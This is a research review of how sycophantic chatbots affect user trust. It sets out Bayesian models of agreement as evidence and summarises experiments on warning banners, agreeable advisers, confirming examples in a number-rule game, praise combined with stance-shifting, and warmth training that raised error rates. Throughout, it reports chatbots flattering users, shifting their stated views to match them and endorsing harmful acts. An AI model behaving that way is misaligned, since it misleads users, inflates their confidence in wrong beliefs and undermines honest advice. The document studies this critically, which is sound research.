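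*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of what happens when users learn about sycophancy. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation saying that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". This banner lowered moral trust by 0.18 standard deviations and performance trust by 0.11, compared with no banner. A banner that said only that the chatbot was an AI made no detectable difference.

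Moral trust fell slightly more, as Mayer and colleagues' definitions would suggest, but the difference is too small to show whether the factors changed separately. Both drops were also far smaller than the collapse in trust that a multiplicative model could produce. The warning made little difference to how understood and cared for participants felt, and it did not reliably change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Some of sycophancy's influence may therefore not depend on the beliefs that the two models describe.

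The experiment tested a mild form of discovering that a chatbot is sycophantic. Participants saw the warning from the start, so none of them came to trust the chatbot and then learned it might be sycophantic. The warning also described what the chatbot might do without explaining why or showing that any particular reply was sycophantic. A user who watched the chatbot give opposite advice to two people might react more strongly.

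### Whether software can be benevolent

One objection to these models is that software has no goodwill or principles, so it makes no sense to ask how benevolent a chatbot is. *Mortal vs. Machine*, which proposes a trust scale for both humans and robots, omits benevolence partly because current robots "cannot manifest genuine goodwill". It keeps ability and value congruence, meaning that the machine weighs priorities as the user would. Sycophancy is still a problem for this scale, because a chatbot that adapts its stance to each user will seem to share almost anyone's values.

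Other authors object only to part of the vocabulary. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) applies ideas from personnel security to AI and concludes that "benign intentions" are hard to transfer to AI systems, but that integrity, competence and consistency carry over reasonably well. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) goes further and describes trust in chatbots as "less of a moral judgment than a functional decision", which comes from convenience and satisfaction with the results. If so, high moral ratings might be little more than a by-product of a useful and pleasant conversation.

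Some respondents share these doubts. Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Can you trust your trust measure?*, let people mark questions about robots as "not applicable", and people did so particularly on questionnaires about the social side of trust. Average scores did not differ significantly when people had this option, which suggests that the average was not inflated by leaving only the answers of people who readily see machines as moral agents. Chatbots converse far more fluently than most robots, so fewer people may find the questions absurd when they are about chatbots.

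The standard models of trust are usually said to apply to machines because they concern what people perceive. Mayer and colleagues limit their definition to a party whom the trustor perceives "to act and react with volition", and they say that the perceived level of integrity is what matters. Lee and See accept that automation has no intentions of its own, but they argue that it embodies its designers' intentions and that people may attribute motives to machines anyway, especially machines that speak.

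Researchers don't always keep to this limit. *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (2025) found that 6 of the 18 definitions of trustworthiness it reviewed drew explicitly on Mayer and colleagues. One set of definitions defines benevolence as an AI's intent to act in users' best interests, which attributes intent to the software itself.

People act on what they perceive, so a belief in a chatbot's goodwill can affect what they do even if the belief is unjustified. One can judge whether it is justified by looking at what the developer trained the chatbot to do and whether its support depends on the user's interests. A user who rates the chatbot 7 out of 7 for goodwill because it backed the share purchase has made a mistake that others can check, since the chatbot would have backed the purchase whether or not it was good for the user.

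## How users take agreement as a sign of accuracy

People often ask chatbots questions whose answers they can't check. Someone who asks whether their lease lets them sublet a spare room may never learn if the chatbot was right, or may learn only when the landlord objects. But users often already have an opinion, and they can compare the chatbot's answer with it. If that opinion is more likely right than wrong, a competent chatbot will agree with it more often than an incompetent one, so agreement is some evidence of competence. Even a rational user who doesn't enjoy flattery should therefore trust a chatbot slightly more when it agrees.

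### How much one agreement should change trust

The lease either allows subletting or it doesn't. Let *c* be the user's confidence, meaning the probability that their own answer is right, and let *a* be the adviser's accuracy. If their errors are independent, the formula given earlier for an operator and a machine also gives the chance that they agree:

P(agree) = *ca* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *a*)

Suppose the user is 70% sure that the lease allows subletting. The chatbot may be a good adviser, right 90% of the time, or a poor one, right 60% of the time, and the user considers these equally likely. A good adviser would agree with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and a poor one with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, then gives

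P(good | agree) = (0.5 × 0.66) / (0.5 × 0.66 + 0.5 × 0.54) = 0.55

Agreement raises the probability that the adviser is good from 0.50 to 0.55, and disagreement lowers it to 0.425. One answer is weak evidence, but five agreements on separate questions of this kind raise the probability to 0.73.

The strength of the evidence depends on how sure the user is. The gap between the two advisers' chances of agreeing is (2*c* − 1) × (0.9 − 0.6), which is zero when *c* is 0.5, so a user who is guessing learns nothing about an adviser from its agreement. For a user who is 95% sure, agreement raises the probability of a good adviser to 0.59 and disagreement lowers it to 0.25. Experts therefore have good reason to doubt a chatbot that contradicts them, as long as their confidence is justified. People who are confident but wrong will reason the same way and lose trust in the advisers who could have corrected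 them.

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) uses this idea to explain slanted news. In its model, consumers who are unsure how good a news source is rate it more highly when its reports match what they already expected. Media firms therefore slant their reports toward their customers' beliefs to build a reputation for quality, even though this can leave everyone in the market worse off. The slant is less severe when consumers get independent evidence of what happened.

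People who rate chatbot responses for training may be in a similar position to these consumers. If a rater can't check the answers and prefers the one that matches their own view, they may be trying to pick the more accurate one. Training could then reward agreement even if no rater wants to be flattered.

### What changes when the user suspects the chatbot always agrees

So far the user has considered only advisers who answer independently. Now suppose they also think the chatbot might agree with whatever they say. They give this a probability of 0.2 and give the good and poor advisers 0.4 each. They are still 70% sure of their own answer.

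| Type of adviser | Probability beforehand | Chance of agreeing | Probability after agreement | Probability after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (right 90% of the time) | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.425 |
| Poor (right 60% of the time) | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.575 |
| Always agrees | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0 |

Agreement now lowers the probability that the adviser is good from 0.40 to about 0.39, because it is more likely to come from an adviser who always agrees than from a good one. Disagreement raises the probability to 0.425, because it shows that the chatbot doesn't always agree. With these numbers, agreement stops counting in the chatbot's favour once the user sees a 15% chance that it always agrees.

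Suspicion matters far more as a conversation goes on. After five agreements in a row, the suspicious user should think it 74% likely that the chatbot always agrees and only 19% likely that it is a good adviser. The user who never considered that the chatbot might always agree would be 73% sure that it was a good adviser. Both users saw the same five answers and calculated correctly, and they differ only in what they thought possible at the start. Experiments are needed to show whether real users discount agreement they expect, and some evidence suggests they may.

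### Confidence in the answer and trust in the chatbot

When a chatbot agrees with users, they can revise both how likely they think their own answer is to be right and how good they think the chatbot is. These two beliefs can change by different amounts or even in different directions.

The user with the lease started out 70% sure. If the chatbot could only be a good or a poor independent adviser, its agreement should make them 87.5% sure, a much larger change than the rise from 0.50 to 0.55 in the probability that it is good. For the user who also suspects that it might always agree, the calculation is

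P(user is right | agree) = (0.4 × 0.63 + 0.4 × 0.42 + 0.2 × 0.70) / 0.68 = 0.82

where 0.63 is the chance that the user and a good adviser are both right, 0.42 is the same for a poor adviser, and 0.68 is the overall chance of agreement. This user thinks slightly less of the chatbot than before and is nevertheless more convinced that they can sublet. Only a user who *knew* that the chatbot always agrees should stay at 70%.

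This may help explain why the warning banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested slightly lowered trust but did not reliably change how right people thought they were. The banner said that the chatbot "may" agree with people when they were wrong, so they could still take its agreement as a sign that they were right.

Agreement can also raise a user's trust in an adviser without raising their confidence in the claim. If a user is already certain of something, agreement can't make them any surer, but it raises the probability they assign to the adviser being good from 0.50 to 0.60. A chatbot could therefore gain trust by repeating things its users already know. An experiment that asks only about users' confidence, or only about their trust, will miss one of these two effects.

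### Experiments on advisers who agree

In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) tested whether people use agreement to judge advisers. Participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds, chose the box they thought had more dots, and rated their confidence. A virtual adviser, shown as a photograph with a recorded voice, then gave an opinion, and participants could revise their answer. The program adjusted the difficulty so that participants were right about 71% of the time, which is close to the user's accuracy in the example above. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the rest got no feedback on individual answers.

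In the first experiment, the advisers' errors were independent of the participants' errors. The 46 participants trusted advisers who were right 80% of the time more than advisers who were right 60% of the time, and feedback had no detectable effect on this difference. Among participants without feedback, the difference in trust narrowly missed statistical significance, but the more accurate advisers did have more influence on their answers. These participants seem to have been able to judge advisers' accuracy by how often the advisers agreed with them.

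The second experiment, also with 46 people, separated agreement from accuracy. Its four advisers covered every combination of being right 80% or 60% of the time and agreeing with the participant 80% or 60% of the time. Pescetelli and Yeung created the agreeable but inaccurate adviser by making it agree especially often when the participant was wrong, as a friend with the same biases might.

Without feedback, participants gave higher trust ratings to the advisers who agreed more, and accuracy made no detectable difference. With feedback, accuracy had the larger effect. Even then, people put more trust in the more agreeable of two equally accurate advisers, although the feedback showed them who was right and they no longer needed agreement as a clue. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people give more weight to evidence that confirms their view.

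The agreeable but inaccurate adviser shows how far agreement can mislead. Out of every ten questions, a typical participant got seven right, and this adviser agreed with 5.5 of those answers and 2.5 of the three wrong ones. The participant's chance of being right was therefore 69% when the adviser agreed and 75% when it disagreed, compared with 70% before hearing from it. Participants should have become slightly less confident when it agreed with them.

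Counting agreements can also mislead people because it ranks an adviser who always agrees above one who is always right. Someone who is right on 70% of questions will agree with the perfect adviser on only those 70%. People can judge advisers better by giving more weight to agreement on answers they feel sure of, since they tend to be surer when they are right. There is some sign that participants did this, because without feedback the accurate advisers had slightly more influence on their final answers, although participants did not report trusting those advisers more. Agreement still affected influence more than accuracy did.

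Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that agreement has a similar effect when the adviser is a machine. Their 301 participants read about pairs of real speed daters and predicted whether one wanted to see the other again. They then saw a machine learning model's prediction and could change their answer. Participants earned a dollar if one of their answers, chosen at random, was right.

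The researchers set the model's predictions themselves. In every group, the model was right on 70% of the first 20 questions, but it gave the same answer as most people on 40%, 70% or 100% of them, depending on the group. People tended to feel confident about these questions, although the majority was wrong on six of them. Participants never learned the right answers. People were usually less certain about the next ten questions, on which the model made the same predictions for everyone.

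On the last ten questions, participants who had seen the most agreement were more likely to switch to the model's answer than those who had seen the least, a difference of 0.49 standard deviations. They also rated the model as more accurate, competent and reliable. Since it had been equally accurate for everyone, these higher ratings reflected only how often it had agreed. They followed it more both when it was right and when it was wrong, so the extra reliance did not make them better at spotting good advice.

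In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 new participants how accurate the model had been on the first 20 questions, either 50% or 80%. This figure affected how much people relied on the model afterwards, while earlier agreement no longer had a detectable overall effect. That fits Gentzkow and Shapiro's prediction about independent evidence. But when the model was 80% accurate, people still considered it more competent and reliable if it had agreed with them more, although they did not follow it more. Lu and Yin suggest that people who had often disagreed with an accurate model began to doubt their own ability.

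In a third experiment, Lu and Yin varied how confident people felt on the questions where the model agreed or disagreed with them. When the model had agreed with people mostly on questions where they felt sure, they relied on it less if it disagreed where they felt sure than if it disagreed where they felt unsure, as the formula predicts. When it had agreed mostly where they felt unsure, their confidence on the questions where it disagreed made no significant difference, which the formula doesn't predict. Lu and Yin conjecture that contradicting a confident user looks like an obvious mistake, whereas agreeing with an unsure one suggests that the model thinks as they do. Their conjecture is based on the 308 of their 402 participants whose overall rates of agreement were comparable.

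*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) found that agreement had little overall effect on how much people relied on an algorithm or how useful they thought it was, unlike experiments in which agreement increased trust. In the study, 493 people predicted whether criminal defendants would be arrested again. The first phase included ten hard cases, and the program made the algorithm match the participant's prediction on nine, five or one of them. Without feedback, people relied on the algorithm somewhat more on difficult cases in the second phase if it had matched them five times instead of once, but nine matches produced no further increase.

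Agreement made people more confident in their own predictive ability, but only when they got no feedback. Among these participants, confidence was 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale with five matches than with one. It was another 0.17 points higher with nine matches, though that difference was less certain.

The difference from Lu and Yin's first experiment may come from the choice of questions. Lu and Yin used questions on which people felt confident, while Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement only on hard ones. When people are nearly guessing, they learn little about the adviser from its agreement. Agreement can still make them surer of their answer if they already think the adviser is good. Fogliato and colleagues' participants had read that the algorithm's probability estimates were well calibrated, meaning that they matched how often people were arrested again. This can't be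 the whole explanation, because participants felt almost as sure on the hard cases (3.5 out of 5) as on the easy ones (3.9), though they were right on only 45% of the hard ones.

### When clinicians agree with an AI

Mental health professionals often have to judge AI advice without knowing the correct answer, since a diagnosis may stay uncertain for months. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave professionals and trained psychology students written descriptions of patients and a mock AI system's recommendations for assessing and prioritising them. Participants trusted and accepted the recommendations more when these matched their initial diagnosis. Those who reported more expertise were more sceptical when the recommendations differed from their judgment.

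Bashkirova and Krpan call this confirmation bias. It may be, but an unbiased clinician would show much the same pattern. The more often clinicians are right about diagnoses, the more reason they have to distrust an adviser who contradicts them. To identify bias, a study would have to show that clinicians distrust conflicting advice more than their own accuracy justifies. Clinicians who *claimed* more expertise were also more sceptical, and those who overrate their own judgment will be too sceptical of an AI that is right.

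Accepting a recommendation that matches one's own judgment also doesn't show much reliance on the AI. A clinician who has already decided that a patient is depressed, and then accepts an AI's diagnosis of depression, has done what they would have done anyway. A better test of reliance is what clinicians do when the AI disagrees with them.

Some clinicians describe this reasoning openly. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* recorded clinicians thinking aloud as they tried out a system. One participant saw no reason to distrust it: "Everything fits with my own clinical judgment from what I've seen." Participants also looked for consistent performance and evidence that someone had validated the system, but agreement was the only one of these they could check on the spot.

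### Agreement through the choice of examples

A chatbot can also confirm a user's belief without stating an opinion, by offering evidence that fits it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) treats sycophancy as a sampling problem. A sycophantic chatbot draws examples that would be typical if the user's hypothesis were true, instead of drawing them from the world as it is. The user doesn't know this and treats each example as independent evidence.

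A guessing game shows the effect. A hidden rule allows only some sets of three numbers, and the player knows that 2-4-6 is allowed. Suppose the player thinks "even numbers" and "even numbers that rise by two" are equally likely to be the rule, and the real rule is "even numbers". Suppose there are 100 possible sets of even numbers, and the numbers rise by two in ten of them. If a chatbot picks one of the 100 at random, there is a 90% chance that the set breaks the narrower rule, and the player can then discard that rule.

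But if the player guesses the narrower rule, a sycophantic chatbot will pick a set that fits it, such as 8-10-12. The player thinks the set was chosen at random, so they believe it had a one-in-ten chance of fitting their guess if the rule is "even numbers", and was certain to fit if the narrower rule is right. Their confidence in the wrong rule should therefore rise from 50% to 91%, and then to 99% after a second such example. Both examples do fit the true rule, and the player's arithmetic is correct. Their only mistake is believing that the chatbot ignored their guess when it chose the examples.

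Across many players the beliefs balance out. Suppose half guess each rule. Those who guess the narrower rule end up 91% sure of it after one example. Those who guess "even numbers" see examples drawn from all 100 sets, so nine in ten of them can discard the narrower rule, and the rest also end up 91% sure of it. The average probability of the narrower rule is 0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.91, which is 0.5, exactly where it began. Batista and Griffiths prove the general result:

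average of P(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = P(*h* | *d*₀)

In this equation, *h* is any hypothesis, *d*₀ is what users knew at the start, and *d*₁ is the example the chatbot supplies. The result assumes that users propose each hypothesis in proportion to how strongly they believe it. Individual users become more certain while the group gets no closer to the truth, even without vanity or wishful thinking.

Batista and Griffiths then ran a version of the game, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960, with 557 people and GPT-5.1-Chat. The hidden rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a set of numbers, stated their best guess at the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. Everyone started with 2-4-6, and the instructions given to the chatbot determined what came next.

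| Chatbot's instructions | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Show even numbers from a random list, whatever the participant guessed | 29.5% |
| Show even numbers that contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Validate the participant enthusiastically, with no instructions about examples | 11.8% |
| Show even numbers that fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Run the game, with no further instructions (default chatbot) | 5.9% |

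People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot. Most of them still failed to find it, but they no longer thought they knew it. Between the first and last rounds, people's confidence rose by 5.4 points with the default chatbot and by 9.5 points with the one told to confirm guesses. It fell by 20.6 points when the examples contradicted people's guesses and by 56.8 points when the examples were random.

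The evidence is stronger for the effect on confidence than for the effect on discovery. Batista and Griffiths predicted that confirming examples would lead to fewer discoveries than contradicting ones, but the difference between 8.4% and 14.1% could easily be chance. People in the random group were more likely to leave before giving a final confidence rating (16.1%, against 1.8% with confirming examples), which may have distorted the confidence comparison somewhat. But the groups' changes in confidence differed by more than 50 points, which is far too much for dropouts to explain.

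The default chatbot produced results much like those of the chatbot told to confirm people's guesses, so it was not a neutral baseline. It may have agreed with people because its training on human ratings rewarded agreement, but Batista and Griffiths point out that it may also have treated a stated guess as a request to verify it, or continued the conversation in the most coherent way.

Participants rated how likely their *rule* was to be correct, not how much they trusted the chatbot, so the experiment shows that their confidence in a belief grew, but not whether their trust in the source did. Other research has found that people rate agreeable replies as less biased, which suggests that many users don't notice the selection. If so, the extra confidence could also affect how they judge other advisers. When an independent adviser correctly contradicts a user who is 70% sure of a wrong answer,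 the user should lower the probability that the adviser is good from 0.50 to 0.425. If a chatbot's examples have already made the user 95% sure, the same correction should lower it to 0.25.

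## How praise and changing stance affect perceived sincerity

Users who take agreement as a sign of competence may still doubt that it is sincere, especially if praise comes with it. Early experiments on computer flattery showed that people can enjoy a compliment they know is empty, but those computers did not change their stated opinions to match the user's. A chatbot can praise users and change its stance to agree with them at the same time. Sun and Wang ran the most detailed experiment so far on this combination.

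### Four chatbots on driverless cars

Sun and Wang had 224 American adults discuss autonomous vehicles with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. They chose this topic because opinion was evenly divided, with 45% of people positive and 40% negative in a pretest. Each participant talked to one of four chatbots, all of which drew on the same articles and started with a balanced view. Two then moved toward the participant's opinion, while the other two kept presenting both sides. In each pair, one chatbot was complimentary and the other neutral.

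When a user in a sample conversation wanted humans to stay in control of cars, the complimentary adaptive chatbot replied, "That's such a brilliant perspective!" The neutral adaptive chatbot told a user who was enthusiastic about driverless cars, "Available data supports your observation." The neutral balanced chatbot answered another enthusiast by listing gaps in regulation, job losses and costs.

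Sun and Wang's chatbots differed in tone as well as in praise and stance. They told the complimentary chatbots to use warm language and show enthusiasm, and the neutral ones to avoid phrases such as "please" and "thank you". Warmth or informality may therefore explain part of any effect attributed to praise, and Sun and Wang acknowledge that their neutral style may have been formal.

Participants noticed the change of stance less than one might expect. On a seven-point scale of how far the chatbot had shifted toward their views, the adaptive chatbots averaged 4.58 and the balanced ones 4.01. The second figure is about the middle of the scale, so even people whose chatbot was told to stay balanced were, on average, unsure whether it had shifted. Average friendliness ratings differ by less than 0.2 points, but the reported significance test implies a larger gap, so one of these figures is probably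 a mistake. More obvious flattery might have had stronger effects.

### Three possible routes to trust

*Psychological reactance* is resistance to a perceived attempt to control what one thinks or does. Sun and Wang measured it by asking participants how angry they felt and whether they had looked for flaws in the responses. Reactance averaged 2.09 with the adaptive chatbots and 2.75 with the balanced ones. Participants with lower reactance tended to have more cognitive trust, or trust in the chatbot's expertise. Sun and Wang estimated that adaptation raised cognitive trust by 0.25 points by lowering reactance (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.42). They found no such gain in affective (emotional) trust (−0.01).

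The balanced chatbots may have caused some of this difference by answering each argument with points for the other side, which can be tiring in a casual conversation. A chatbot that described both sides once and then listened might have caused no more reactance than one that agreed.

*Social presence*, the sense of being in contact with someone, averaged 4.10 with the complimentary chatbots and 3.56 with the neutral ones. Higher social presence was associated with higher cognitive and affective trust. A complimentary manner raised cognitive trust by an estimated 0.16 points and affective trust by an estimated 0.27.

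*Perceived authenticity* is how genuine the chatbot seems. A chatbot scored low if participants agreed that its responses felt artificial, that its messages seemed insincere, or that it was "pretending something just to please its users". Adaptation made no significant difference to the score overall (p = .81), even though the last statement nearly describes sycophancy, because its effect depended on praise. The adaptive chatbot seemed less authentic than the balanced one when both were complimentary (3.55 against 4.03), but more authentic when both were neutral (4.09 against 3.71).

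This interaction was statistically significant but small (p = .033, partial eta squared .02), explaining about 2% of the variation in authenticity that the other factors leave unexplained. The evidence for each separate change is weaker. Each average has a standard error of about 0.2, which gives a p-value of roughly .09 for the drop among complimentary chatbots and .19 for the rise among neutral ones. The experiment provides some evidence that praise changes the effect of adaptation, but it doesn't establish that adaptation makes a complimentary chatbot seem less sincere or a neutral one more so.

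Sun and Wang designed their experiment to detect a medium-sized interaction. If the true interaction is as small as the one they found, an experiment of the same size would detect it only slightly more than half the time.

### From authenticity to trust

Sun and Wang conclude that adapting its stance makes a complimentary chatbot less trusted and a neutral one more trusted. They base this on a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, here authenticity. For cognitive trust, adaptation changed the effect of praise through authenticity by an estimated −0.16, with a confidence interval from −0.37 to −0.01 that barely excludes zero. They do not report a direct test of whether praise and adaptation interacted in their effect on trust.

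Participants rated authenticity and trust in the same questionnaire, so the analysis can't show which affected the other. Someone who distrusted the chatbot because it got a fact wrong might also have called it insincere.

Even if authenticity affects trust, the effect is slight. The interaction effect on authenticity was 0.86 points (0.48 + 0.38), so an estimate of −0.16 means that each point of authenticity corresponds to about 0.19 points of cognitive trust. A complimentary chatbot that lost 0.48 points of authenticity by adapting would lose about 0.09 points of trust, far less than the estimated gain of 0.25 from lower reactance. One can't simply add these figures, because they come from separate analyses and the gain is an average across complimentary and neutral chatbots. But adaptation may still have raised trust overall, even in the complimentary chatbot.

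Participants' comments are better evidence that combining praise with a changing stance puts some people off. Twenty-six people, probably close to half of those who talked to the complimentary adaptive chatbot, were sceptical of it. One compared it to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. But a man who talked to the neutral adaptive chatbot noticed that it agreed with him and attributed this to his own arguments: "I think I was making good points".

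Neither praise nor adaptation detectably changed participants' attitudes to driverless cars. In an exploratory analysis, 72.9% of people with an initial leaning kept or strengthened it after talking to the neutral adaptive chatbot, compared with 57.1% for the neutral balanced one. These figures include people whose views did not change, so they are weak evidence that the chatbot entrenched anyone's views.

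*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compared trust directly but did not vary praise. Average trust was 5.49 for a balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that reinforced the participant's opinion and 4.56 for one that opposed it. The balanced and reinforcing chatbots both scored significantly higher than the opposing one. The experiment found no evidence that agreeing earns more trust than staying balanced, though with 83 participants it could have missed a modest difference. One participant found the opposing chatbot unreliable because "it changed its opinion to mine when I questioned it once".

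### Why praise could make agreement suspicious

Flattery and insincere agreement are both forms of ingratiation. According to JoVE, a publisher of science videos, people who pretend to agree on important issues can avoid suspicion by disagreeing on minor ones. A chatbot that always agrees with and compliments the user does nothing to reduce suspicion.

Too many positive claims can also weaken one another in advertising. *Make three claims when trying to persuade*, a 2014 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes research by Suzanne Shu and Kurt Carlson, who found that positive claims about a product improved people's impressions up to the third, but a fourth made people sceptical of all of them. This happened when people knew the source wanted to persuade them, and users may not assume that of a chatbot.

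A user who reasons carefully could also become suspicious. Suppose the user thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be one of three types. A genuine adviser agrees half the time and, independently, praises half the time. A pleaser does each 90% of the time. A scripted program, which hardly responds to what the user writes, does each 10% of the time. The table lists the probabilities given by Bayes' rule next to Sun and Wang's results.

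| What the user sees | Probability that the adviser is genuine | Sun and Wang's closest match | Perceived authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement without praise | 0.58 | Adaptive, neutral | 4.09 |
| Praise without agreement | 0.58 | Balanced, complimentary | 4.03 |
| Neither | 0.23 | Balanced, neutral | 3.71 |
| Both | 0.23 | Adaptive, complimentary | 3.55 |

When a chatbot agrees with users without praising them, it seems unlikely to be a scripted program, so it comes across as more genuine. If it also praises them, users are most likely to conclude that it is trying to please them, so agreement makes it seem less genuine. The neutral, balanced chatbot may have scored low because it seemed to ignore what people told it. I chose these probabilities to illustrate the reasoning, and matching only four averages is weak evidence for it. Researchers could test the explanation by asking participants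 whether a chatbot seemed artificial because it was too eager to please or because it was unresponsive.

*How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), a University of Florida article about the experiment, suggests another explanation: people recognise excessive flattery but often miss a change of opinion when the tone is neutral. This is plausible, but the ratings of how far the chatbots shifted (4.58 and 4.01) combine the complimentary and neutral versions, so they can't show whether people noticed adaptation less without praise.

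Other social cues can also reduce trust. Cheng and colleagues found that a human-like style and sycophancy together raised moral trust by less than their separate effects would suggest. In *CompanionSim* (2026), an American sample rated chatbots instructed to act like companions slightly lower on likability and cognitive trust. Claiming a relationship with the user consistently lowered both ratings.

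### Models trained to be warm

Warmer chatbots can also be less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the responses from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style without changing the content. They then trained five models, ranging from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten responses.

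The tests covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised error rates by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on medical questions, the largest rise. When the user expressed sadness, the gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points.

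The researchers also added false beliefs to the questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." On these questions, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. It was already about 7 points higher when the user gave no opinion, so only about 4 points of the gap reflect a greater tendency to agree with the user, and the rest reflects a general loss of accuracy.

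Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, to check whether any further training would have reduced accuracy in the same way. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Instructing models to be warm also tended to reduce accuracy, but less consistently than training them to be warm.

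In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that warmth is the root cause of lost accuracy. They trained three small models on ChatGPT conversations in their original tone, and these models generally lost at least as much accuracy as models trained on warm rewrites of conversations from the same source. On a test of common misconceptions, for example, both versions of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74% to 65%. Shi and colleagues mainly blame the mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions.

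Both findings could be right. The cold-style comparison used larger models, while Shi and colleagues used small ones, which may lose abilities more easily during further training. They also trained on about ten times as many conversations. But even when their training data better matched the tests, uniformly warm training lowered all three models' scores on a test of honesty by 9 to 23 points. Varying the tone to suit the task led to higher scores on that test than uniform warmth did for every model. Their sycophancy test is less informative because the models resisted the user's view less than 7% of the time even before this training, which left little room to get worse.

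Newer models also show a tension between warmth and accuracy. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Telling the models to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but most also became colder toward users. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested 13 mostly small models, and nine were more sycophantic when they played more agreeable characters.

None of these tests measured whether users trusted the models. People might trust a warm model more even though it makes more mistakes, which would be the worst outcome for calibrated trust. Or they might find its agreement insincere and discount it. To find out, researchers would need to have people use the original and warm models on questions with known answers, then measure trust and reliance.

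Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested how a chatbot's warmth affects people's reliance on it. They gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that initially answered half of them wrongly. The warm version gave the same answers but added emojis, emotional language and the opening "Amazing question!" Participants could check the answers online.

Participants had about twice the odds of choosing the chatbot's wrong answer when they used the warm version (p = .030). Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases over-reliance. But the estimated effect of warmth was almost as large when the chatbot was right, and narrowly missed significance (p = .057). Warmth may therefore have made people more willing to follow the chatbot in general, not worse at recognising its errors. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether participants consulted other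 sources. The questionnaire measured trust in chatbots in general, not in the one participants had just used, so the experiment can't show whether people followed the warm chatbot because they trusted it more.

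## Chatbots that take the user's side in conflicts and politics

A chatbot can take the user's side without saying anything false when a question has no answer that can be looked up, such as whether the user was wrong to leave their sister off a party guest list or whether gun laws should be stricter. Two sets of experiments, one on personal conflicts and the other on politics, tested how this kind of agreement affects people's judgment and what they think of the chatbot.

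### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in March 2026 that eleven models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The figure is a difference in percentage points, although Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported it as a chatbot being 49 percent more likely than a person to do so. On general requests for advice, people endorsed what the writer had done or planned to do in 39% of cases. The models' average was 48 points higher, at about 87%, which is more than twice as often. A relative increase of 48% would have given only 58%. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases and the community in none, so a percentage increase can't be calculated. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) attributes the 49% to these two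 sets of prompts together, which is consistent with the average of 48 and 51, 49.5.

The 87% rate for general advice includes only responses that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected what the user did. The typical model gave such a response to only 885 of the 3,027 requests. Cheng and colleagues also gave the models 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. When the models took a clear position on these, they endorsed the act 47% of the time on average.

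In July 2026, *Science* published a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University about the study. Meng (2026), in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, accepts that the experiments show a causal effect on users but questions their method. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes one objection: "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically." A friend who hears about a conflict will probably be kinder than a stranger on Reddit, so chatbots might seem less unusual when compared with friends.

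In their reply to Meng, Cheng and colleagues say that the right comparison depends on the role people expect AI to play, and that users often give one chatbot several roles, such as adviser, editor and assistant. They chose judges with no stake in the conflict because people often see AI as a neutral outsider. Paid online raters gave similar results, but it isn't yet known how friends would compare. This defence is stronger for users who want an outside opinion than for those who want comfort. Meng's objection doesn't affect the findings on trust, because those come from comparing one chatbot's replies with another's.

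### Three experiments on personal conflicts

The study includes three preregistered experiments, with analysis plans fixed in advance, and 2,405 participants in the United States. Two experiments used written scenarios in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In one scenario, a man spending Christmas at his brother's home tells his parents that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Participants imagined being this man and read a reply that either approved of his behaviour or called it inconsiderate. They then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, and rated how right they thought they were and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising.

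The style experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. The source experiment used only neutral-sounding replies and varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written them.

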